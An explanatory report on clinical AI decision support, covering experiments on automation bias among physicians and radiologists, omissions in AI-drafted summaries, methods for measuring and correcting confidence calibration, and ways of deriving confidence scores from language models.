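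The physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. In the trial's 2025 preprint, their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest never saw its errors, so the effect on physicians who consulted it was probably larger than the average.

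Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial shows how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than with good advice, but not whether they did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone. The cases were also fictitious, so no patient could be harmed. Even so, these doctors had far more preparation than Scout's users get from Duke's eleven-minute course.

### How much experience helps

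Experienced clinicians are harder to mislead, though how much harder varies between experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

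Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar experiment with 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 made-up breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each report had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. For each report, the residents assigned a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is, and then chose a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later.

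| Readers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents, early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The figures for radiologists are the share of mammograms they rated correctly, and those for residents are the share of correct decisions about what to do next. Wrong advice barely affected the advanced residents but cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists almost in half. The tasks differed enough to explain some of this gap. The residents read text that already described the findings, while the radiologists had to find them in an image. The wrong risk estimates also differed from the reasonable ones by a median of 41 percentage points, so a resident who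 understood the report had a good chance of noticing the error.

The largest drop was among early-stage residents who read about a cancer with a misleadingly low risk estimate. They chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was reasonable.

Residents often sensed when the AI's estimate was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the estimate was 4 when it was reasonable and 2 when it was wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also found that in 18 of the 93 cases (19.4%) where a resident assigned the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, the resident still chose a next step that followed the AI. A resident might, for example, correctly classify a finding as suspicious and then recommend routine screening because the AI had put the risk of cancer low.

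If this result holds up, it weakens the case for read-only access, because it means that a clinician can see the error and still act on the advice. But the residents saw the AI's estimate from the start, so the study cannot show that any of them changed a decision they had already made. They also chose the wrong next step 16% of the time even when the estimates were reasonable. Another figure in the same analysis is inconsistent with the article's totals. The article reports that residents combined a wrong category with the right next step in only 4.3% of evaluations, but 93 correct categories and 101 correct next steps out of 150 imply at least 5.3%.

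These experiments also test a weaker form of review than Criterion 4 requires. The residents saw a percentage and a short interpretation, but no explanation of how the AI had produced them. Software that gave no such explanation would probably be a device under FDA's guidance. The trial with ChatGPT is closer to what clinicians see in a chat tool, where they can read the reasoning in prose, though that reasoning can seem plausible even when the answer is wrong.

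### When the advice is usually right

Researchers who study automation bias often give clinicians far more wrong advice than a good product would. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made half of the estimates wrong. Such studies can measure how people respond to errors but cannot show whether the software does more harm than good.

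The eardrum study is better suited to that question because Yi and colleagues used a real model's predictions, 95% of which were correct for the main diagnosis. The 13 clinicians made 1,300 assessments in each session. With AI, they corrected 384 diagnoses they had got wrong three months earlier, but made errors on 46 they had previously got right. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Junior residents improved the most, from 54.4% to 86.6%, while professors went from 78.7% to 89.7%.

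Even the figure of 46 new errors overstates the harm. Only 13 of them came after the AI disagreed with a clinician's correct first reading. In the other 33 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so it can't have misled the clinician. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 errors to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice.

That number is small partly because the AI was so rarely wrong. The published counts imply that the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong in only 41 to 46 assessments. Clinicians switched to a wrong diagnosis in 13 of these, or about three in ten, compared with only about 4% of assessments in which the AI agreed with a correct first reading. The images the AI misread may have been harder for people too, so some of this difference may not be due to automation bias. Still, it suggests that clinicians are also vulnerable to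 the errors of an accurate system, and that they benefit overall because those errors are few.

The study probably overstates the benefit. All the clinicians first read the images without AI, so some of the improvement could come from learning or memory. Yi and colleagues also left out every image on which their two expert annotators disagreed, which would have removed many of the difficult ones.

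Clinicians can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases in which it differed from their first reading, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those. If they had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have been right in 95% of assessments instead of 90%. Medical Economics reports that in other research, when AI alone outperformed people, having a person double-check its work made the results worse.

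This could be an argument for removing the clinician from the decision, but only for tasks where the clinician knows nothing that the software doesn't. In the eardrum study, both had only the same still image. A doctor who prescribes apixaban, however, can weigh the patient instead of relying on the recorded weight. Most experiments on automation bias use written cases or images, which leave out this advantage, so they may underestimate how often doctors catch errors that come from a bad record.

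A trial with real patients also found less deference than the experiments might suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A classifier trained to tell the two groups of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They took this as evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. If its assessments usually matched what they would have concluded anyway, their notes would look much the same whether or not they had checked its work.

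### Facts that a summary leaves out

A summary can also omit something important, which is harder for a clinician to notice than the errors described so far, all of which appeared on the screen. Suppose the woman who needs apixaban had a serious stomach bleed four years ago. The software correctly summarizes her diagnosis, drugs and laboratory results but leaves out the bleed. The doctor clicks on every citation, and each leads to a note that supports the claim. To discover the omission, the doctor would have to remember the bleed, ask her about it or search the chart, and the summary saves no time if the doctor has to read the whole chart to be sure.

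A false statement is easier to catch than an omission because it gives the doctor something to check. If the summary wrongly claimed that the patient had a bleed last month, the doctor could open the cited note or ask her. The FDA wants software to indicate when expected information is missing from the record, but that wouldn't help here because the bleed the model failed to mention is in the record.

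TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford. Software built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted nightly summaries of patients' hospital stays and emailed them to 11 hospital physicians. The physicians could use the drafts when they discharged patients, and did so for 57% of 384 discharges. In safety feedback on 100 summaries, they most often reported omissions (25%), followed by inaccuracies (20%) and hallucinations, or invented content (2%).

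The software's design may partly explain the low rate of hallucinations. It cross-checked its drafts against the patient's notes and added citations to reduce invented claims. Citations are less useful against omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to attach a citation to.

The omissions seem to have been fairly harmless. Most concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about a diagnosis, or details that deserved more emphasis. The physicians rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk. The researchers stress that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that no omission changed immediate decisions about care.

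However, the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true rate could be higher than 25%, and the omissions they missed may have been of a different kind. They had also been treating the patients, which made gaps easier to spot. A doctor who relies on a summary to learn a new patient's history would probably miss more. To find out how many, researchers could have someone read the full chart without seeing the summary and list the facts that matter for the next decision. They could then check which of those facts the summary left out and count how many of these omissions the doctor noticed.

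## What a confidence score claims, and how calibration is measured and corrected

Clinicians miss some errors even when they look for them, so it would help them to know which recommendations most need checking. A confidence threshold can help identify these only if wrong recommendations tend to get lower scores than correct ones. This is separate from whether a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right, and software can do well on either test while failing the other.

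### What a score of 0.90 means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the recommendations turn out to be correct. Of all the recommendations with a score of 0.90, 90% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration in a form equivalent to this:

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Confidence scores are calibrated if recommendations with score p are correct with probability p. This definition applies to groups of recommendations, so one error doesn't prove miscalibration. If the software gives a wrong apixaban dose a score of 0.95, it may still be calibrated, because one in 20 recommendations with that score should be wrong.

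A confidence score also differs from a risk estimate. A risk model might estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack at 10%, whereas a confidence score is about the software's own recommendation. Researchers check the calibration of both in the same way, and much of the medical evidence on calibration comes from risk models.

Measuring calibration also requires deciding what counts as correct. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda. They counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the treating physician's prescription. They acknowledge that a match doesn't prove the treatment was the best one, since prescriptions also reflect which drugs are available and affordable.

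A hospital has a similar problem if its reviewers judge recommendations only against the record. They would mark the apixaban dose based on the old weight as correct, so the scores could look perfectly calibrated even though some patients got the wrong dose.

### A worked example with 1,000 recommendations

Suppose pharmacists at a hospital review 1,000 past recommendations and decide which were correct. These numbers are invented.

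| Confidence score | Recommendations | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Gap between score and share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | |

The software's accuracy is 80%, but its average score is 0.87, so it is overconfident. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group:

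ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |share correctₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of recommendations in group m, and N is the total. For the table, this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Confidence scores can take any value from 0 to 1, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, before measuring calibration. The measured calibration error depends somewhat on the number of bins. If half the recommendations in a bin have scores that are too high and the other half have scores that are too low, the errors can cancel out and make the bin look well calibrated.

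A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. All three points from the table would lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many cases are in each bin, so a large gap from the diagonal may affect only a few patients.

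With a threshold of 0.90, the software flags the 400 recommendations in the lower two groups. These contain 140 of the 200 errors, and the other 60 get through without a warning. A hospital that took the score of 0.95 literally would expect only 30 errors among the 600 unflagged recommendations, half the real number.

### Telling correct recommendations from wrong ones

The threshold catches 70% of the errors because wrong recommendations tend to have lower scores than correct ones. This property is called discrimination and is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve shows the share of correct recommendations and the share of wrong ones that pass each possible threshold.

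The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. For the table it is about 0.71.

Software can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for flagging errors. If it gives each of 1,000 recommendations a score of 0.80 and 800 are correct, its ECE is 0. But a threshold of 0.80 or lower lets all 200 errors through, and a higher one flags all 1,000 recommendations. Its AUROC is 0.5 because correct and incorrect recommendations get the same score.

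Conversely, badly calibrated scores can still separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. If every correct recommendation scored 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, a threshold between the two would catch every error. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding which answers to pass to a person.

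Calibration is still useful because it lets a hospital infer the maximum error rate from its threshold. If scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.80 means that at most 20% of unflagged recommendations are wrong. Otherwise, the hospital has to measure the error rate at each threshold.

Poor calibration can greatly change how many patients are selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison, in two million patients, of two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. With the traditional cutoff of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

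A hospital that compared only AUROCs would have chosen the model that leads to overtreatment. Many published studies would not have revealed the problem, because studies of medical machine learning omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026).

### A single number for both properties

The Brier score takes account of both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

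Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

The outcome is 1 if recommendation i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better. At a confidence score of 0.95, a correct recommendation adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident errors raise the sum sharply.

The software in the table has a Brier score of 0.1475. The software that always gives 0.80 has a worse one, 0.16, although its ECE is perfect. To see why, it helps to split the Brier score into three parts:

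Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the share of correct recommendations varies between groups with different scores. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.16 for both systems. For the table, the sum is 0.0055 − 0.018 + 0.16. For the constant score, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the sum is 0.16. The software in the table does better because its separation of risky recommendations from safe ones outweighs its slight miscalibration.

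*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) used this split to compare two versions of a medical image model. One version wrote its answers as text, and the other gave a probability for each possible answer. The two were about equally good at classifying images, but the ECE was 0.26 for the first version and 0.08 for the second.

For findings on chest X-rays, reliability improved from 0.1294 to 0.0010, but resolution dropped from 0.0776 to 0.0102. Resolution can't be high when a model is rarely wrong, so the drop isn't necessarily a bad sign. The error rate among retained answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, fell from 24.7% to 1.3%. This improvement can't be seen from either part of the Brier score alone. The two versions also differed in their training, so the output format may not explain the whole improvement.

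### Correcting the scores

If the scores are too high, a hospital can correct them without changing the model. It first needs the model's recommendations on cases from its own patients that the developers did not use in training, along with a reviewer's verdict on each recommendation. It then fits the correction to some of these cases and tests it on the rest. A correction fitted to training cases could leave the scores too high, because a model may do much better on those cases than on new ones.

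**Temperature scaling** is the simplest method. Before a model gives probabilities, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The method divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

corrected score = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₖ/T))

Here z₁ is the logit of the answer the model recommends, and the other terms belong to the alternatives. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, higher temperatures bring them closer together, and lower ones push them apart. The answer with the largest logit stays the same, so the model's accuracy does not change. Fitting T means trying different values and keeping the one that gives the reviewed outcomes the highest probability.

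If each recommendation in the invented table is a choice between two doses, the best temperature is about 1.4, which reduces the ECE from 0.07 to 0.02. It can't correct the scores in the lowest group, because the recommended dose of the two always keeps a score above 0.50.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

For a model with two options, z can be the difference between their logits. The number a stretches or compresses the scores, while b shifts them all up or down. With a = 0.865 and b = −0.35, the formula almost exactly reproduces the share correct in all three groups of the table, though real data would rarely fit this closely.

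**Isotonic regression** sorts the reviewed cases by score and, without assuming a formula, replaces each score with the share of recommendations that were correct at that score. It never gives a higher original score a lower corrected one. If 70% of recommendations were correct at a score of 0.80 but only 66% at 0.85, the method would merge the two groups and give both the same corrected score, between 0.66 and 0.70.

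| Original score | Share correct | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Temperature scaling looks worst here, but the comparison is unfair because each method is tested on the cases used to fit it. This favors more flexible methods, which can fit chance patterns that don't recur in new cases. Guo and colleagues tested several corrections on new images, using a network that sorted them into 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which required fitting more than 10,000 numbers, raised it to 25.5%.

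A small hospital may struggle to collect enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve of a risk model. For confidence scores, this would mean at least 200 wrong recommendations and 200 correct ones. The hospital in the example finds 200 wrong recommendations among 1,000, but if its software were wrong only 5% of the time, pharmacists would have to review about 4,000 to find that many.

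### Better numbers, same ranking

A correction is monotone if it never reverses the order of two scores. Platt scaling with a > 0 is monotone, and so is temperature scaling when there are two options. In the table, recommendations that started at 0.95 still rank above those that started at 0.80, whichever correction the hospital uses. The AUROC therefore stays at 0.71, and the hospital still has to flag the same 400 recommendations to catch 140 of the 200 errors.

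Experiments outside medicine confirm that temperature scaling can change calibration without changing how the scores rank cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that screen online content and found that temperature scaling made the expected calibration error (ECE) 2.8 to 6 times smaller but did not change the error rate at any level of coverage. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label images pixel by pixel. Temperature scaling raised their ECE slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043, because the scores were already close to calibrated, and the ranking again stayed the same.

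However, the flags change if the hospital corrects the scores without adjusting the threshold. After temperature scaling, the top group in the table has a score of 0.89, so a threshold of 0.90 would flag all 1,000 recommendations. The hospital would have to lower the threshold, for example to 0.85, to restore the original 400 flags.

Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York use a model that estimates patients' risk of malnutrition and refers those at high risk to dietitians. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) found that the model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but overestimated their risk. Correcting it with a method much like Platt scaling shrank the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 19 percentage points to 1.

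After the correction, though, the model identified only 35% of malnourished patients, down from 75%, and raised fewer false alarms. Liou and colleagues expect that lowering the threshold would let it identify more malnourished patients again. A hospital that applied the correction without lowering the threshold might have harmed patients even as the model's measured calibration improved.

Temperature scaling usually keeps cases in the same order, but it can reorder them when there are three or more options. In an example from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), two cases score 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, their scores become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order flips. The first case has two equally strong alternatives, while the second has one close rival and a third option that is almost ruled out. Such reversals affect few cases, so a hospital can't rely on them to improve its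 flags.

Isotonic regression can make the ranking coarser by turning different scores into ties, and no threshold can then flag one tied prediction without the others. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found this coarsening with a similar method that replaces all the scores in a bin with one value. The method gave the best calibration overall but reduced the AUROC in most cases.

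To rank cases better, the software needs information that the original score doesn't already reflect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction must also use features of each case to improve the ranking meaningfully. For drug doses, one such feature might be the age of each input. A correction that lowered the score when the recorded weight was two years old could flag the apixaban recommendation, which temperature scaling could not distinguish from other recommendations with the same score.

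### Why an average can hide rare conditions

ECE gives every case equal weight, so a rare condition barely affects it. Suppose 1,000 recommendations all have a score of 0.95. Of the 990 for common conditions, 945 are correct, but only five of the ten for a rare disease are. Overall, 950 of the 1,000 are correct, so the ECE is exactly 0, even though the score overstates accuracy for the rare disease by 45 percentage points.

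Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, found a related problem when they used language models to read reports of spinal MRI scans. The software looked for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the lower spine, and about 95% of the answers were "no". Its score was the probability that narrowing was present, so most scores were close to 0 and fell into the lowest bin. Because that bin dominated the ECE, large errors among the few higher scores hardly affected it.

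Their solution, the Imbalanced Expected Calibration Error, uses the same gaps as ECE but gives sparse bins more weight. The weight of bin m is

weightₘ = (1 − γ) × (nₘ / N) + γ × (1 / M)

where M is the number of bins and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the measure is the ordinary ECE. At 1, every bin counts equally. Strong and colleagues used ten bins and set γ to 0.3. A bin with 95% of the cases then gets a weight of 0.695 instead of 0.95, and a bin with 0.5% of them gets 0.0335 instead of 0.005, almost seven times as much.

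One set of scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, which looks almost perfect, but an Imbalanced Expected Calibration Error of 0.08. A third measure, which puts equal numbers of cases into each bin, gave 0.05. Strong and colleagues argue that this third measure still mostly reflects the negative cases, because they fill most of the bins.

The new measure has two weaknesses. Researchers choose γ by judgment, so two teams could report different results for the same scores. The measure also gives more weight to the bins with the least data. The test set had 540 cases, so a bin with 0.5% of the cases would contain about three, and one different outcome could change the result noticeably.

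The new measure also gives extra weight to unusual scores rather than unusual diseases. In the invented example with the rare disease, every recommendation has the same score, so the new measure would also be 0. Only a separate check of the ten patients could reveal the problem, and ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. For a very rare disease, a hospital may not know what the score means and may have to flag every such recommendation.

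Averages can hide differences between larger groups too. Before the correction at Mount Sinai, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 24 percentage points for women and 15 for men. The model ranked Black and White patients about equally well, but its calibration differed between them, which a hospital comparing only AUROCs would have missed.

### When to measure again

Calibration describes one model's scores for one group of patients. A vendor can replace the model with a more accurate one and still make the scores less trustworthy. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.9% for one network and 16.5% for a larger, newer and more accurate one on the same set of images. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some of the most recent image models were among the best calibrated. A hospital can't assume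 that an update will make the scores better or worse. If the new scores were already calibrated, keeping the old temperature of 1.4 would make them too low.

Moving a model to another hospital can also worsen its calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries, developed at 18 European and American centers where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of patients had it, yet the model overestimated the risk. Its estimates were also too extreme, and researchers had to refit it to local data. Differences in laboratory test kits or in how staff take measurements can cause similar problems.

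In the study by Rajesh and colleagues, 86% of recommendations with scores of at least 0.85 matched the physician's prescription in one group of Ugandan patients, and 92% did in the other. A clinic that wanted 90% agreement could have used a threshold of 0.85 for the second group but would have needed a higher one for the first.

Even at a single hospital, the mix of patients can change. For example, 80% of the recommendations with a score of 0.90 might be for simple prescriptions, of which 95% are correct, and 20% for complex ones, of which 70% are correct. Overall, 90% are correct. If the hospital opens a kidney clinic and complex prescriptions rise to half of the recommendations with that score, only 82.5% will be correct, although the model and its scores have not changed.

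To notice such a change, the hospital has to keep reviewing some unflagged recommendations as well as the flagged ones. In the table of 1,000, pharmacists who checked only flagged recommendations would miss the 60 errors with a score of 0.95, and they would not notice if that number rose to 100. Checking a random sample of unflagged recommendations would reveal the increase, but it would take up some of the pharmacists' time that the threshold was supposed to save.

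## How language models produce confidence scores, and how well these track medical errors

The corrections described so far require an initial confidence score. A classifier that chooses between two apixaban doses provides one, because it computes a probability for each dose. A language model that writes "start apixaban 5 mg twice daily" computes probabilities for words rather than doses. Developers have to derive a confidence score from these or get one another way, and their choice of method affects how many errors a threshold can catch.

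### The probability of the words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the text so far, including the patient's chart. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × … × P(tokenₙ | all earlier tokens)

As Tang and Chen point out, this is not the probability of the decision that the text expresses. One reason is that the same dose can appear in many wordings, as in these invented figures:

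| What the model might write | Probability |
|---|---|
| "5 mg twice daily" | 0.50 |
| "5 mg BID" (a common abbreviation for twice daily) | 0.30 |
| "5 mg every 12 hours" | 0.10 |
| "2.5 mg twice daily" | 0.07 |
| Anything else | 0.03 |

The doctor sees "5 mg twice daily", which has a probability of 0.50. But the first three wordings all mean the same dose, so the model's probability of recommending that dose is 0.90.

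A probability of 0.90 is the chance that the model will write this dose after reading this chart. It equals the chance that the dose is right only if the model is calibrated. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, cite evidence that models start out fairly well calibrated, but that their token probabilities become less reliable after developers train them on people's ratings of their responses. This training helps turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

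When there is a short list of possible answers, developers can compare their probabilities directly. Tang and Chen did this for a model that writes its answers as text, computing the probability of each option's wording and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With the figures above, comparing only "5 mg twice daily" with "2.5 mg twice daily" gives 0.50 / 0.57, or about 0.88. This works for a drug with two standard doses but is much harder for a question such as "Why is this patient short of breath?", because someone would have to list the possible answers first.

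### Five ways to get a score

| Method | What the score measures | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood or entropy | How probable the model's words were | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Only the model's text | A few tokens |
| True-or-false check | The probability that the model calls its own answer true | Token probabilities | One short query |
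| Agreement across samples | How often repeated answers have the same meaning | Repeated queries and a way to compare meanings | Often five to ten times the computing |
| Probe | The output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal values | Access to those values, and many answers already marked right or wrong | Almost none after training |

**Token likelihood** takes little extra computation because the model already calculates the probability of each token, but some vendors do not share these probabilities. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*.

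The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. If a recommendation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of only about 0.006. Developers therefore often use an average per token, which here is 0.95, but an average can hide a low probability on an important token. If the token that gives the dose, which matters most to the patient, had a probability of only 0.50, the average would still be 0.944. Some methods give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer.

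Entropy uses all the tokens that the model could have written at a given position, not just the one it chose:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. High entropy in the tokens that give a dose is a warning sign, but at the start of a sentence it may only mean that there are many ways to begin.

**Stated confidence** requires only a line in the prompt, such as a request for a number from 1 to 10. Senoglu and colleagues consider it the most practical method for deployment, but poorly calibrated without further training. The model generates the number in the same way as any other text. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dharshan Kumaran in which stated confidence tracked how committed a model was to its answer more than whether the answer was correct.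 Models also tend to repeat a few numbers, which creates ties that no threshold can separate.

In a **true-or-false check**, the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the score. Machcha and colleagues note that models can sometimes predict whether their answers are correct when the question has the right format. Models may also be lenient when grading their own answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models grade their own answers to medical questions. Four of them marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did.

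**Agreement across samples** relies on the randomness in how models generate text. The software sends the model the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy adapts this method to free text by grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating entropy over the groups, so different wordings of the same dose do not count as disagreement.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a model's errors from its internal values as it answers. It may pick up information that does not appear in the answer's text. But a hospital cannot train a probe if the vendor provides only the model's output, and a new version of the model would normally need a new probe.

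### Two scores for the apixaban dose

In the apixaban case, the record lists the patient's weight as 64 kg, but the patient weighs 58 kg, so the correct dose is 2.5 mg. With the invented probabilities above, summing token likelihood over the different wordings gives the wrong dose a score of 0.90. This meets the hospital's threshold of 0.90, so the recommendation appears without a warning.

Now suppose the software asks the model ten times instead. It writes "5 mg twice daily" five times, "5 mg BID" three times, "5 mg every 12 hours" once and "2.5 mg twice daily" once. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.17, which suggests a lot of doubt. After grouping by meaning, there are nine answers for 5 mg and one for 2.5 mg:

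semantic entropy = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Nine of the ten answers agree, so the agreement score is also 0.90 and there is still no warning. Both methods measure only how strongly the chart leads the model to answer 5 mg.

Repeated sampling could help if the chart contradicted itself. Suppose a nurse's note from this morning gave the weight as 58 kg, while the structured field still showed 64 kg. Some of the ten answers might use the weight from the note. A split of six to four would give an agreement score of 0.60, and the software would flag the recommendation.

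The cost depends on how much of the work the software repeats. At Duke's median cost, ten searches of a patient's full history would come to about $15. Repeating only the final answer would be cheaper, but every answer would then rely on the same retrieved notes, so if the search had missed the nurse's note, all ten answers would be generated without it.

### Stated confidence on brain scans

In November 2026, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues published a detailed test of stated confidence. They gave eight models 3,888 single image slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each showed a tumor or gross abnormality. The models also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Of the slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest came from 100 healthy volunteers.

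None of the models was good at the task. In the glioma patients, every model's average of sensitivity (the share of abnormal slices identified) and specificity (the share of normal slices identified) was below 70%. Their stated confidence didn't reflect this poor performance. MedGemma-4B, a model that Google trained for medical use, reported an average confidence of 0.95 while missing more than half of the abnormal slices.

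The researchers then tried every possible threshold on the glioma patients' slices. No threshold left any model with a set of answers whose error rate was 5% or less, even though the researchers chose thresholds after seeing the results. When they allowed an error rate of up to 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and the other models could keep at most 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no abnormality, the average was 0.905 whether the model was right or wrong. The score therefore indicates which answer the model gave, which the doctor can already see.

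Such a score can still seem informative in one group of patients and misleading in another. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive if correct answers tend to have higher scores, into two parts:

covariance = q(1 − q) × (μ_yes − μ_no) × (PPV − NPV) + differences within each answer

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and μ_yes and μ_no are the average confidences in "yes" and "no". PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The last term is the useful one because it is positive only if right answers have higher scores than wrong answers of the same kind.

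Gemma-4-12B gives higher confidence scores to its "yes" answers than to its "no" answers. Among the glioma patients, 83% of its "yes" answers were right, compared with fewer than half of its "no" answers, so confidence correlated positively with correctness. Among the healthy volunteers, "no" always counted as the right answer, so the wrong answers got the higher scores. The correlation reversed direction between the two groups for all eight models.

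If a hospital validates software in a specialist clinic and then uses it more widely, a larger share of the software's "yes" answers can be wrong because abnormalities are less common. About 70% of the glioma patients' slices were abnormal, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

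Confidence was also almost as high on difficult cases as on easy ones. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest lesions at nearly twice the rate of the smallest, but its average confidence was only slightly higher for the largest (0.96 versus 0.95).

Some of the errors may be debatable, because the correct answers came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan, whereas the models received one slice from one type. When the researchers kept only large lesions and normal slices far from any outlined area, four models still had no threshold that met the 5% target. The test covers one yes-or-no question, and a model might do better with a full scan and the patient's history.

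### Token probabilities may carry more information

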